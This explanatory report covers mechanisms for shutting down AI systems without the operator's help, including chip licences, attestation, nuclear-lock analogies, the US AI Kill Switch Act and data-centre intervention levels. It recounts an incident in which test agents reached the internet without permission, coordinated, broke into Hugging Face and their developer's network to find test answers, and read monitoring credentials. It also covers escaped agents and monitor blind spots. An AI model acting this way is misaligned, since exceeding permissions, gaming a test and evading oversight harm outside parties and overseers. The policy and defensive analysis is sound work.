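# Technical mechanisms for keeping AI systems under human control, whoever owns or operates them

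## What does it mean for human control to hold whoever runs an AI system?

Running an AI system requires model weights, which are a file of learned numbers, and computing power, which for a large model means many specialised processors, or AI chips, in a data centre. The company or person who runs the system is its operator. Most ways of limiting or stopping an AI system depend on the operator, who sets the rules for its use, monitors its behaviour and switches it off if something goes wrong. Researchers in hardware security and AI policy have proposed mechanisms that would not depend on the operator in this way. Some would be built into the chips, others into the model or into the accounts and networks through which AI systems act. Most of the hardware mechanisms are still designs.

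### One model in three hands

Suppose a developer runs a capable model on its own servers and sells access over the internet. It has a policy on who may use the model and for what, contracts with its customers, and administrators who can turn the model off. These controls work to some extent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure that OpenAI set up after its AI agents (systems that act through software tools and accounts with limited supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

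A government can also shut off a model by ordering its developer to do so. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it pulled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). They stayed offline for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and the shutdown depended entirely on that compliance.

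Now suppose a company abroad buys several thousand AI chips and runs the same model in its own data centre, under a contract with the developer. The developer's policy binds only the developer's staff. The buyer has no monitor or 30-minute rule unless it chooses to copy them, and its own administrators control the off button. The developer can rely only on the contract, which is only as good as the developer's ability to notice a breach and find a court with power over the buyer. Chip makers have already faced this problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming processors and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service.

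Finally, a thief copies the weights and runs them on other chips. The thief never signed a contract, has no company policy to follow, and is the system's administrator. Even if the developer shuts down every server it owns, the stolen copy will keep running, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, as Rozenshtein notes. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is in much the same position without any theft. The thief still needs chips, electricity and, for most purposes, a network connection to run the model.

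### What counts as operator-independent control

Operator-independent control still works when the operator is unwilling, unknown or replaced by someone else. The thief is a replacement, and the foreign buyer may prove unwilling. An unknown operator is plausible too. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers an AI agent that has escaped a contained environment without the knowledge of the company that deployed it.

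Monitoring does not meet this definition, because it detects problems without stopping them. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, half went undetected in all ten trials and only 8 set off the monitor every time. Even a monitor that caught all 40 would only alert someone, and an unwilling operator could ignore the alert. States face the same problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, studies how far states could determine whether other states are complying with an AI agreement. A state that discovers a breach still has to find a way to stop it.

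Legal duties rely on the threat of a penalty. Recent US proposals would require kill switches in AI systems, and some would let officials order their use, but someone with access to the switch still has to obey. The threat of a penalty may well be enough for a company with a head office and a lot to lose. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say it is not enough for terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment or powerful states that can resist it.

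Some safety research tries to make models accept correction and shut down when their operator tells them to. This helps if the model is dangerous and the operator is trustworthy, but if someone steals the model, its obedience makes it more useful to the thief.

### Where a mechanism can sit

Control that does not depend on the operator has to act on something the operator needs but does not fully command. Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. They call whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner", who need not be the technology's developer or owner. The table lists six places for a mechanism and, for each, a party other than the operator who might control it.

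| Place | What a mechanism there could do | Who might work it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Stop or slow the chip when its permission runs out | Chip maker or regulator |
| Data centre | Disconnect one chip, or the whole site | Data-centre owner or power supplier |
| Model weights | Keep the weights unreadable except on approved devices | Developer |
| Hosted service | Refuse requests or close accounts | Company hosting the model |
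| Agent permissions | Withdraw the credentials an agent needs | Whoever issues the credentials |
| Network | Block an address or cut many connections | Network provider |

No single place to put a control covers all three kinds of operator. A hosted service can shut out a customer by closing their account, but a thief has no account. A mechanism in the chip could stop the thief, but only if the thief's chips contain it.

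### Keys, signatures and attestation

Many of these mechanisms use a few ideas from cryptography. The authoriser, the party whose permission a mechanism requires, has to deal remotely with a machine in someone else's building and needs a way to know which machine it is and what it is doing.

The starting point is a pair of linked numbers. The holder keeps one of them, the private key, secret and hands out the other, the public key, freely. From a message *m* and the private key, the holder computes a further number *s*, the digital signature. Anyone who has *m*, *s* and the public key can run a check:

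verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

In a sound scheme, the check returns "true" only if the matching private key produced *s* from exactly that message. If someone changes one character of *m*, the check fails. A signature therefore shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It does not hide the message, and NIST, the US standards institute, states this limit explicitly in its glossary entry *digital signature*.

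An authoriser can sign a permission that the chip checks before it continues to work, which is the core of a chip licence. The chip needs only the authoriser's public key to check the signature, so an owner who takes the chip apart does not learn how to sign new permissions. The chip can also sign reports about itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that generates its own key pair, shares the public key before measurement begins, and then signs its records of how much computing it has done.

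A chip's owner could still save a good report in January and send it again in June, and the signature would pass. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the chip signs its report and the nonce together, so a saved report contains the wrong number. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, relies on nonces to show that a device produced its evidence for the current check.

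Remote attestation combines these pieces into a signed statement by hardware about what it is or what software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a general description of the method, divide the work among three roles:

1. The attester is the device, which produces signed evidence about its own state.
2. The verifier compares that evidence with what a device in good order should report.
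3. The relying party takes the verifier's result and decides what to do, such as admitting the device to a network or sending it a secret.

One of their examples is close to the case of the foreign buyer. A manufacturer sells devices with an encrypted machine-learning model already stored on them. A protected part of the device goes through attestation with the manufacturer's server, which releases the decryption key only if the device passes. The attackers the manufacturer wants to keep out may include the customer.

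None of this works if malicious software can write the report. Devices therefore start up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the next program, usually by taking its digital fingerprint, before letting it run. That program then measures the operating system, and the measurements go into the evidence. Nothing checks the bottom layer, called the root of trust, so everyone has to trust it. Designers prefer to put it in hardware. NIST's *Roots of Trust* explains that when security relies on software, a flaw in any component beneath that software can undermine it.

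Attestation only produces a report, which somebody must act on. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a timer in protected hardware that automatically forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh results about the system's health. It is meant to defeat malware that takes over a machine and blocks updates. Hardware already enforces other rules in everyday products. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications even after a customer has bought the phone.

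### The lock on the warhead

Nuclear weapons raised a similar problem around 1960. The United States kept some of its bombs on allied airfields in Europe. An American inspection team found aircraft in Germany and Turkey ready for take-off, with working nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if a pilot suddenly decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead.

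The permissive action link, or PAL, was a better solution. It is a lock in the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code, and the authoriser can keep the code far from the airfield. President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The earliest were little more than combination locks. Later designers buried the lock inside the weapon, so that entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass it would disable the weapon until a factory rebuilt it.

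Permissive action links (PALs), the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, can separate possession from control. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not operate it, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. But a lock depends on the people who keep the codes. According to the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, the US Strategic Air Command worried that codes would be unavailable in an emergency, and set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has disputed his account.

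The analogy with AI breaks down because model weights can be copied, whereas a thief who steals a warhead takes its lock too. Encryption can tie a copy of the weights to particular devices, but once a single readable copy gets out, no code can be used to recall it. O'Gara and colleagues argue similarly for controlling hardware, because people can easily copy data and algorithms and share them around the world, while a chip is a physical object that can be withheld. The closest AI counterpart to a PAL is therefore a lock on the chip. The match is looser because the chip is something the dangerous object needs, not the object itself, and the same chips do a great deal of harmless work.

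Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can distinguish civilian energy production from weapons work by measuring how far a facility has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from prohibited ones.

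### Four tests

Control that holds whoever runs an AI system can't depend on the operator's cooperation. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, does depend on it. When the operator gives the order, the product blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. Axios quotes the company as saying that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product may protect a business from its own agents, but it offers no protection against a business that wants its agents to keep running.

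A large AI system runs across many machines and has no single off switch. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a full-chip kill switch disrupts other work on the same system, and that many threats do not require a complete halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down.

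In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, meaning a minimum number that must agree. If the owner has this power, the rules give no protection against the owner. If a foreign government has it, the buyer has reason to worry that the government will use it against them. Pakistan had a similar worry when the United States considered sharing PAL technology, fearing a hidden switch that would let Americans disable its weapons.

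A control mechanism can fail open, letting the system run without permission, or fail closed, stopping it when nobody wanted it to stop. The US military resisted PALs for a long time, partly because it feared a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis. Petrie and colleagues lean towards failing closed. Their chip would wipe its signing key if anyone tampered with the enclosure, and could also permanently disable itself. With remote shutdown, an attacker, or an AI system acting against human wishes, might also seize the mechanism and turn off computers that people's safety depends on.

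## Can governments shut down an AI system without its operator's help?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents inside isolated computing environments. They ran without some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and passed messages to one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed, and then broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's research network to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board during the break-in were among those 198. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible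 for most of the activity.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. A monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the company opened a security incident, rebuilt the service the agents had misused, and restarted the tests. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. Its investigators linked the two events the next day, and OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21.

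By then the agents had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, Axios reports. OpenAI could still stop the tests, and it later deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI was presumably willing to act throughout, but for weeks it did not understand that it needed to. Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own servers before OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

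### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). A kill switch here means the ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system in an emergency. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the Hugging Face break-in and the June order that took Anthropic's models offline, for which the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law. It also notes that the law doesn't currently require developers to be able to shut down their models. The break-in added urgency to a bill that was already in draft. The sponsor's copy of the text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

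A company that falls under the Act would have to be able to:

- stop the model's inference, which is the computation that produces its output;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. It would have to consider a graduated scheme that matches the response to the severity and immediacy of the risk. The mildest measures slow the model's output, limit users' access or reduce its computing power. Beyond those, the company could disable a single capability, suspend the model or shut it down, and could move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' announcement lists throttling among the things developers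 must be able to do, but the bill's text only requires DHS to consider mandating it. DHS would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies could face the duty before they see the guidance.

DHS could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

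- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

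Only the second requires any harm. The fourth is broad enough to cover fairly minor misbehaviour, although an order must be proportionate to the incident. But DHS must determine that an incident has occurred before it can order anything. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text includes credible risk as a reason for graduated measures under the rules, but not in the emergency power.

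A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users what is happening and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS then checks compliance through audits, remote data or a site visit. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

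DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model, the minimum for the Act to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, and the larger fine would be nearly fifteen times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 15% of revenue, and such a company might decide to pay it for a while. DHS could impose either fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so a fine would not stop a system within hours. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

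The "AI Kill Switch" bill would give the government authority to order a shutdown but leave the technical ability with the company. DHS would hold no key and have no connection to the company's servers. In a television interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that the developer needs the ability to shut down a dangerous model, "or the government has to have ability to shut it down". ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments should have kill switches of their own, because a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency might need to stop several companies' systems at once.

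### Which systems the Act would reach

The Act applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, regardless of what the developer actually paid. A company falls under the Act if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

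The table applies these conditions to five cases. All five assume that the model cost enough to develop.

| Who runs the model | Does the Act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells access and earned $500 million from the model last year | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| The same company, running a second model that it has not released | Unclear | The company qualifies, but it offers this model to nobody |
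| A company that uses its model only internally | No | It offers the model to no third party |
| A hosting company that sells access to a model it downloaded and earned $500 million from it last year | Apparently yes | The conditions concern who operates the model, whoever developed it |
| A person or group privately running a downloaded or stolen copy | No | It offers no access and has no revenue from the model |

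The bill is hardest to apply to unreleased models. Its access and revenue conditions both refer to "such technology", which seems to mean the same system that cost $100 million to develop. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) accordingly treats the bill as covering systems offered to third parties. But a company that qualifies because of one model must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an expensive unreleased model. On this reading, OpenAI would need a kill switch for its research models as well as its products, but a company that built a powerful model and sold nothing would still not need one.

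Under the narrower reading, each model counts as a separate technology. A new model would have no revenue from the previous year, so the Act would not apply to it until at least the next January, however many people were using it. DHS could correct this when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year, taking into account what the systems can do, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available.

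A downloaded copy remains a covered technology, because downloading a model does not change what it cost to develop. But the Act does not cover whoever runs the copy unless they meet its other conditions. The text contains no exemption for open-weight models, although Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect them, since a developer cannot fix a model that other people have already downloaded and changed. A large hosting company with enough revenue from an open-weight model would seem to qualify. DHS could then order the company to stop its own copies, but that order would not stop copies run by anyone else.

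The bill does not limit its definitions to American companies, and DHS could investigate abroad where the law allows. The bill would not apply to the foreign buyer with its own data centre if that buyer used the model only for its own work. If the buyer sold access and earned enough, the bill would apply, but the fines would have little effect unless the buyer had assets or customers in the United States.

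### Would the Act have applied to the incidents behind it?

The bill's emergency power would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power, and Broadband Breakfast also points out that the breach began during a test.

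The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS could counter that the agents were no longer being red-teamed once they were inside Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or address tests that affect outside systems, so a court might accept either view. The uncertainty affects more than one incident, because Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked other organisations' systems during testing. Lieu has cited such hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly.

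The June order against Anthropic also fits the bill's definition of a covered incident poorly. The sponsors say the problem was that the models were too good at hacking, but a dangerous capability is not a covered incident unless the system conceals it or does something else on the list. So the emergency power might not have applied to either episode the sponsors say the bill addresses.

Timing would also have been a problem. A company has 15 days to report an incident after it becomes aware of one, and OpenAI became aware after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. DHS can send an order only to a company it has identified, and OpenAI itself did not recognize its connection to the intrusion until July 20.

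### Other bills, and two measures aimed at the machines

H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which appears to be S. 5417. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide when to use it. This is weaker than the House bill, which would let an official give the order. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid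 debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried such an open-ended duty could extend to search engines and medical software. He offered a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused. The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had found that senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to move.

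Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has introduced his own kill-switch legislation. Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal on November 12.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, but it did not become law. It applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and every copy they controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Companies that run large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the machines used by any customer with enough computing power in use to train such a model. This requirement came closer to operator-independent control than anything in H.R. 9917, because the owner of the machines could have stopped a customer who refused to stop.

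California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. On September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order that asks experts to consider a shutoff for AI systems but does not require anyone to build one.

If a state did require one, Congress might override it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's description of the bill does not mention shutdown rules, so states might still be able to set them. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

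The UK government rejected an amendment that would have provided for emergency shutdown at data centres. That amendment and the cluster clause in SB 1047 were the two measures that targeted the machines rather than the AI company, and both have failed.

### Levels of intervention

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that the proposals leave unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Feldgoise and colleagues partly answer the second question. They start from the emergency shutdown systems that are routine in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. They set out levels for AI, from the chip to the network, but caution that these are only a rough guide and do not correspond neatly to the layers of a real AI system.

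Each level has a party responsible for intervening, and each allows both narrow actions, such as disconnecting one chip, and broad ones, such as disconnecting a whole data centre. Broad actions disrupt more services that share the equipment, so the paper recommends that officials look for the least disruptive action that would end the incident.

Whether these levels work without the operator's help depends on who owns the machines and the data centre. Many companies run their models on rented machines, which the owner can disconnect without the company's agreement. If the company owns its data centre, an authority would have to go to the power supplier or the network provider, and neither offers precise control. Large data centres keep batteries and generators in case the grid fails, so cutting the power supply may not stop the computers straight away. Cutting the network leaves the computers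 running but prevents the model from serving users or acting on outside systems. This may be enough if the danger comes from what an agent is doing online, but it does much less to stop an operator from training a new model inside the building.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests finer controls within the data centre, including kill switches on the chips, limits on the connections between chips, and methods of classifying the machines' work. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so restricting their connections could hinder training while smaller jobs continue. The paper proposes that authorities decide which sites need oversight based on their computing capacity. However, somebody would have to install these controls before an emergency, and if the operator were unwilling, the government would need a way to get them installed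 and keep them in place.

Cloud companies, power suppliers and network providers already have much of the ability to disconnect a customer. H.R. 9917 would instead direct emergency orders to the company that operates the model and sells access to it, which does not seem to include a cloud provider that only rents out machines.

### Stopping a hosted model, and stopping an agent on the loose

Feldgoise and colleagues list questions for officials to answer before they issue an order: where the incident is coming from, which action or combination of actions would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. These questions are much easier to answer in some incidents than in others.

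Suppose a criminal has an account with a company that hosts a model and is using it to attack other people's computers. The company can see from its records which account is sending the requests. It can close the account, block the internet address or withdraw the software the criminal uses to give the model its tools, and DHS could order it to do so under the Act if a covered incident had occurred. It is uncertain whether deliberate misuse by a customer counts as a covered incident, since the bill refers to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". The company can then check whether the requests have stopped. If the criminal opens new accounts faster than the company can close them, the company can take the whole model offline, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

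Suppose an agent has escaped from a test without its developer noticing and is running on machines at five cloud providers in several countries. Officials would first need to know where the model itself is running. The agent's programs may be spread across the providers while the model that directs them still runs on the developer's servers. In that case the developer can cut off the model everywhere at once, and the providers only have to clean up what the agent left behind. The July incident was roughly like this, because the agents were acting inside Hugging Face's systems but were part of tests that OpenAI was running and could stop.

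If the agent has copied the model weights to the rented machines, the developer's off switch can no longer stop it. Each of the five providers has to identify which of its customers' machines are running the agent and disconnect them. If each has a 90% chance of doing so within a day, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. The agent keeps running if even one provider is slow or doubts the request. If the agent can obtain more machines in the meantime, the providers that acted promptly may have to start again.

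Officials could take broader measures, such as cutting off whole data centres or blocking large ranges of internet addresses. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that an escaped agent may call for both broad measures and more coordination, and they accept that a serious enough incident could justify the disruption. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Checking that a shutdown has worked is also harder than with the hosted model, because a provider can confirm that the agent has gone from a particular machine but cannot rule out copies on machines nobody has checked.

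## How can a chip be made to stop working without permission?

An authority may be unable to find a smuggled AI chip or get an instruction to it. The smuggler can run the chip in a building that has no internet connection and is shielded from outside signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore rejects the idea of sending chips an "off" signal.

The alternative is a chip that works only while it has an unexpired licence, so it stops unless somebody keeps supplying new ones. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, a term for devices such as the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go of it. Hiding the chip or cutting its connection doesn't help the smuggler, because it also cuts off the licences.

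A chip licence is separate from the legal licence a company may need to export the chip, although a government could make one depend on the other.

### From export controls to chip licences

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and asked for technical ideas that might support them. Two research reports on the subject came out in January 2024.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, is genuine and up to date. Where required, it would also check for an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and block the chip if there was none. CNAS intended this for cases where the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of export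 controls, or where the user refuses to take part in legally required verification. Early versions could be delivered as firmware updates on chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely, with the chip licence tied to the terms of the export licence.

The other report came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and described a scheme called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues, who include the RAND report's lead author, divide the scheme into three parts: a licence that limits how much work the chip may do, a meter on the chip that counts the work done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip at the limit. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the licence itself and doesn't have to contact a server. The licence can reach the chip by any route, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for delivery on physical media.

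The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations, or data moving between the chip and its memory or other chips. Heavy traffic between chips is a sign of training spread across many of them, while energy use shows only that the chip is busy. Many chips already keep such counts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has counters for most of these quantities. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them a weak basis for policing an owner who wants to cheat.

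In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would do the work of a hundred licensed ones, and a three-month training run would take 25 years. The chip could still do light work and, presumably, load a new licence.

Intel On Demand already requires customers to buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor, so a licence can switch hardware features on. But someone with smuggled chips may have no lawful way to get a licence, and so has a much stronger reason to attack the lock than an Intel customer, who can buy one.

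### Licences for chips already in use

A scheme that needs new hardware leaves out every chip already sold. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, therefore looked for the simplest version that might run on existing chips after a firmware update. The chip must check that firmware is genuine before starting it, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three requirements, though they don't specify how much of the protected memory is free.

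Petrie's example licence contains a device ID, a licence ID and an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, all signed by the regulator. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. A chip running at 2 gigahertz, or two billion ticks a second, would use up this allowance in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. Petrie prefers clock cycles to other measures because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. A chip also probably has several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering.

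When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks in memory for a licence and checks that:

- the device ID matches the chip's own;
- the licence ID is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before;
- the allowance is a sensible number, and not a negative one;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If a licence passes, the firmware records its ID, adds the allowance to the meter and lets the chip run normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and stays halted until the owner supplies a new licence.

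Licensing should be a minor nuisance for approved owners. They could store several licences on a chip so that work doesn't stop when one expires, and an owner whose data centre has no internet connection could collect the device IDs and email them to the regulator. Petrie thought the firmware would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Those limits had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a licence check applies to all work.

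To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip has to keep a permanent record in protected memory of the licences it has used. Petrie suggests keeping this record in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, but there may be only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence burns one fuse and the chip lasts five years, 100 fuses allow a new licence every 18 days, and 20 fuses allow one every three months. A regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long for the current licence to run out. Any unused licences the owner had stored would lengthen the wait, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that its old licences are used up before they issue more.

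The firmware design also needs the owner to cooperate once, by installing the update, and a smuggler whose chips run the old firmware has no reason to do so. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it, or that installation become a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Once the update is installed and the chip blocks older versions, the owner's willingness matters much less. But a single serious flaw in the firmware could then unlock every chip that runs it.

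### The embedded off-switch, step by step

Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy, which Petrie calls a security block, contains a random-number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, a counter for the allowance, and a small piece of logic that the chip can't work without. That logic might be an adder, or a switch that sends data left if the address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The authoriser's public key is built into the block's wiring.

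Every block goes through the same cycle on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its piece of logic doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits, and the chip passes it to the authoriser, most likely through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
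5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero the logic halts, and it stays halted until the block receives another valid licence.

The nonce replaces the permanent record of used licences. An old licence fails because it was issued for an old nonce, so the block doesn't need to keep any record while the power is off. Petrie's firmware paper had already mentioned this arrangement as a fallback for chips without suitable memory. The block also holds only the public key, so it has no secret for an owner to extract. The owner carries the messages in both directions but can do nothing useful with them except deliver them.

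The messages are small. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks sends 16 kilobytes at each renewal, and one with 10,000 blocks sends 160 kilobytes. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes is close to the smaller figure. Petrie accepts that some data centres may object even to messages this small, especially those that keep their machines off the internet, because any outgoing message could in principle carry stolen data.

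### Why thousands of blocks?

Petrie's design reverses the usual disadvantage of defending a computer system, which is that the defender has to close every gap while the attacker needs only one. If an attacker unlocks one block, the chip gets back one adder or one switch, and the rest still doesn't work. To use the chip, the attacker has to get past the other blocks as well, without damaging the logic inside them. Petrie writes "every block" in one place and "most" in another. The number presumably depends on how much of the chip can be missing before its results are useless.

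Suppose an attacker has a method of altering a block that works 99.9% of the time and ruins the chip otherwise. The method would succeed on 999 out of 1,000 chips that each had only one block to alter. If a chip had 10,000 blocks, the chance of altering them all without ruining it would be 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, which isn't true if they share a design flaw. Someone who found an error in the signature circuit could use it on every block, and someone who stole the authoriser's private key wouldn't need to alter any blocks. To guard against shared flaws, Petrie suggests mixing several designs on one chip. Some blocks could use signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Others could replace random numbers with a block ID combined with a counter that goes up each time the block uses a licence.

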